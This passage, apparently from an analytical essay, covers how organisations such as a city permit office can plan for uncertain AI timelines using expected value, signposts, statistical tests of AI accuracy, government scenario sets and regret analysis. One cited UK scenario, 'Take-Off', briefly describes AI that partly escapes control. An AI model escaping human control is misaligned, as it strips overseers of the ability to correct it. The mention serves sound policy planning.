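An organisation that does many things at once can plan them for different futures. In 2020 the American government backed six Covid-19 vaccines, two of each of three types, before anyone knew which would work. Two were in use by December, while the makers of another delayed it because it produced too weak an immune response in older people.

Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to dates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, arguing that well-informed people disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that nobody should plan for a narrow range of years. Even forecasters known for early dates are quite unsure. For example, Kokotajlo's most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of it arriving by then and a 10% chance of it arriving after 2050. Ord's own 80%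 range for AI with dramatic effects on the world runs from three years to a hundred.

Ord argues that people should prepare somewhat more for early dates than the probabilities alone suggest, because they are least ready for those, and should also keep some projects that are useful only if the change comes late. He warns against two common mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, since it probably won't until the change is already happening.

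One of Ord's examples is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. Ord puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about one in five. Even if the book would then be worthless, its expected value is still 80% of what it would otherwise be. If the next best project can't come too late, a project three times as valuable is still the better choice until its own chance of coming too late reaches two-thirds.

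This argument still uses probabilities, so it doesn't help someone who has no idea whether the chance is one in five or four in five. But it does show that many decisions need only a rough estimate. The permit office could apply it to training. Suppose a new official becomes fully useful after two years, and there is a 30% chance that AI will have taken over most of the work by then. The training keeps about 70% of its value, which may be enough. The office could also spend some money on teaching officials to check AI drafts, which helps if change comes early, and some on sorting its files, which helps in almost any future.

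### Signs that come early enough

A signpost is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that leads an organisation to reconsider or change its plan. It is useful only if it appears early enough to give the organisation time to notice it, decide what to do and do it.

Suppose AI drafts of complex decisions become worth using once 80% of them are right. The office needs nine months to connect the software and train its staff, and it tests AI every three months, so it may need twelve months in all. If AI's progress on these files follows METR's curve with a slope of 1, its odds of success double each time its time horizon doubles. The table shows how much warning different test results would give.

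| Sign: share of drafts right | Doublings until 80% | Warning at 3.6 months each | Warning at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 33% | 3 | 11 months | 21 months |
| 20% | 4 | 14 months | 28 months |

At the faster pace, an office that waits until half the drafts are right will be about five months late. To be ready in time, it would have to start preparing when four drafts in five are still wrong, which would be hard to explain to the council. Results on the office's real files may not follow METR's curve at all, and a rerun every few months would show how fast they are changing.

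Some changes come with too little warning for a signpost to help. If a supplier can end its service with three months' notice and a new official needs two years of training, the office has to start training people before any notice arrives, so plan C keeps trained staff throughout. A change in the law is easier to track, because a bill that allows automated decisions may take a year or two to pass.

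Testing AI on the office's own past cases is probably the best way to judge its ability. A researcher at Epoch AI ran a similar test on three tasks from one job, but an office can use far more. It should choose files that represent its work, use them as they first arrived, and keep them from suppliers, who could otherwise tune their systems to them. Recent cases are safer because many cities publish their permit decisions, and a model may have been trained on some of the older ones.

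A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often AI is right. Suppose the office tries AI on 40 shed and fence applications and it decides 36 correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 77% to 96%. If it decides 180 of 200 correctly, the score is still 90%, but the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%.

### False alarms, and who decides

Suppose the office will let AI decide these simple cases only if it is right about 90% of the time, so it requires at least 36 correct answers out of 40. A system that is right only 80% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing. If the office repeats the test every three months with new files, and the system never improves, there is a 47% chance that it will pass at least once within two years.

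The office could require two passes in a row, which cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 4%. But a system that really is right 90% of the time passes a single test only 63% of the time and two in a row only 40%, so the office would often miss a system that is that accurate. A larger test works better. With 200 files and a pass mark of 170, the weaker system passes about 4% of the time and the better one about 99%.

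The office should accept more false alarms when preparing costs little compared with being unprepared. If preparing costs half a million and being unprepared costs four million, preparing is worthwhile once the chance of needing it exceeds one in eight. This assumes that preparation prevents the whole loss. The office can also act in stages. It might repeat the test and ask its lawyers for advice after one good result, but wait for a second before signing a contract or stopping hiring.

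Someone also needs the authority to act on the test results. If only the council can change the staffing plan, an office manager who sees a good result may have to wait eleven months for the next budget meeting. The council could approve and fund the first small steps in advance and keep the larger decisions for itself. The people who run the test should have little to gain from the result, because a supplier would like the system to pass and officials who fear for their jobs might like it to fail.

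More people need to agree on the goals than on the choice of test. The table of three plans counts only the city's costs. It leaves out the applicant who waits four months, the official who loses a job and the tenant with an unsafe staircase. Including them could change which plan has the lowest regret, and a forecaster has no special authority to decide how much each should count.

### How governments use scenarios for AI

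Public bodies have begun to apply parts of these methods to AI. Most have started with scenarios, descriptions of possible futures that a government can test its policies against. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still do |
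|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | A range of tasks that take people hours, not always reliably | Give detailed instructions and context, and check the results |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people up to a month | Set the general direction and the limits |
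| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | Work with AI where necessary |

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four scenarios. The experts they interviewed mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", but thought a wide range of outcomes was possible and had little confidence in their own predictions.

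The analysis uses information up to October 2025. By November 2026, METR was measuring time horizons of about a working week in software, so for well-specified software work AI has already passed the level at which it stops in the first scenario. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. The "Plateau" scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* became outdated sooner, because it describes models still fumbling basic reasoning tasks in 2026. Scenarios with dates are useful partly because people can notice when one has become impossible.

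The British government has already replaced its first set of AI scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office built the original set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They picked five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The office removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative. The new set has six uncertainties because the office decided to treat the use of AI and the loss of jobs separately.

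The new scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which legal and social limits hold AI back, to "Take-Off", in which it outperforms experts at nearly everything and partly escapes control. They leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and test it. The permit office could test its own plans in the same way. In "Slow Burn", many AI start-ups collapse after a market correction in 2028, and the office's supplier could easily be among them. This is one way the third future in the office's table could come about, and plan B would do worst in it.

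The Government Office for Science also points out a weakness in its own scenarios, which generally assume that more capable AI leads to more use, although law, culture or cost could keep use low. That is roughly what happened in American radiology. An organisation with strict legal duties should therefore add a scenario in which AI is excellent but hardly anyone is allowed to use it. The OECD's four scenarios are even less complete for this purpose, because they describe what AI can do but leave its use in institutions largely open.

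Sarma and colleagues at RAND divide policies into those that help whenever advanced AI arrives, such as training staff to evaluate AI systems, and those that make sense only if it arrives at certain times. They also say a government should respond to a dangerous ability as soon as a model has it, but can base help for workers on actual job losses and wages. It still has to build the system for paying benefits and retraining people beforehand, because the necessary laws and offices take years to set up.

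One sign they suggest is AI that completes software projects of several weeks by itself, but they doubt that crossing such a line should trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to last for years, but people argued each time about what the result meant, and no single milestone changed policy much. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) considers signs more reliable when governments agree on them in advance. It argues that governments without a regular procedure for reviewing plans tend to react to whichever risk is in the news. It recommends preparing first what would help in many futures, together with cheap protection against the worst ones.

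These two positions are compatible if the agreed sign triggers a review. In the permit office, a good test result could automatically lead to a second test and a council debate within two months, but leave open the decision to stop hiring. Automatic action is easier to defend for small steps that the office can easily undo.

### Objections

An organisation can buy too much flexibility. Plan C costs 5 million more than A if little changes and 7 million more than B if AI takes over. Suppose short contracts and training cost another 7 million in every future. C would then never be the cheapest plan on average, whatever the chance of a rapid takeover, if the other two futures were equally likely. Yet its largest regret would be 15 million, still lower than that of A or B. An office that looked only at regret would still choose C and pay more for flexibility than it was worth, so it should calculate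 the bands as well.

Sarma and colleagues discuss a related argument, that governments should prepare for early dates because being unprepared does more harm than preparing too soon. They point out that this argument, taken to extremes, could justify almost any expense. Money spent on an unlikely future isn't available for present problems, and nobody can count the useful projects that never started because of premature rules.

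Critics also object that scenarios hide probabilities instead of avoiding them. Planners who leave a future out treat its chance as zero, and those who include an absurd one may let it decide the outcome. Readers given five scenarios without likelihoods may assume that all five are equally likely, or choose the one they find most comfortable. This criticism is fair for any exercise that stops at the scenarios, but it applies less to the permit office's calculation, which shows how likely a rapid takeover must be before the choice changes. Anyone who thinks a future is missing can add it and see whether the bands move.

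A stranger flaw of regret is that it depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose a supplier offers plan D, an expensive contract that pays a lot of compensation if the city has to withdraw the system. D costs 80 million if little changes, 60 million in a rapid takeover and 30 million after a withdrawal. The lowest cost after a withdrawal is now 30 million instead of 50 million, so C's largest regret rises from 8 to 28 million, while A's stays at 25 million. The rule now leads to A instead of C, although the office doesn't want D and the costs of A and C haven't changed.

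Comparing average costs avoids this problem, since adding D doesn't change how A compares with C. The office should at least check whether its choice changes when it adds or removes a plan. It also helps to think carefully about which plans to include, because a good new plan may be more useful than a better rule for choosing among the old ones. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that the applied methods focus more than standard decision theory does on how people set up a decision, including which options they consider.

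Good forecasters can still help, but the value of their forecasts is limited. If the chance of a rapid takeover is 50%, plan C costs 44.3 million on average. An office that knew the future could always choose the cheapest of the three plans and would pay 37.5 million on average. Even perfect foresight would therefore be worth no more than about 6.8 million, and real forecasts are worth less.

A forecast has value here only if it could change the plan. If a trustworthy panel persuaded the office that the chance was 10% instead of 50%, the office would switch from plan C to plan A and save about 4 million on average. If the panel moved the estimate from 40% to 60%, the office would keep plan C and save nothing. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters can tell planners what to watch and when to reconsider. They also want forecasts of how the outcome depends on the decision. The permit office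 could ask its forecasters how likely a rapid takeover is if the council changes the statute next year, and if it doesn't.
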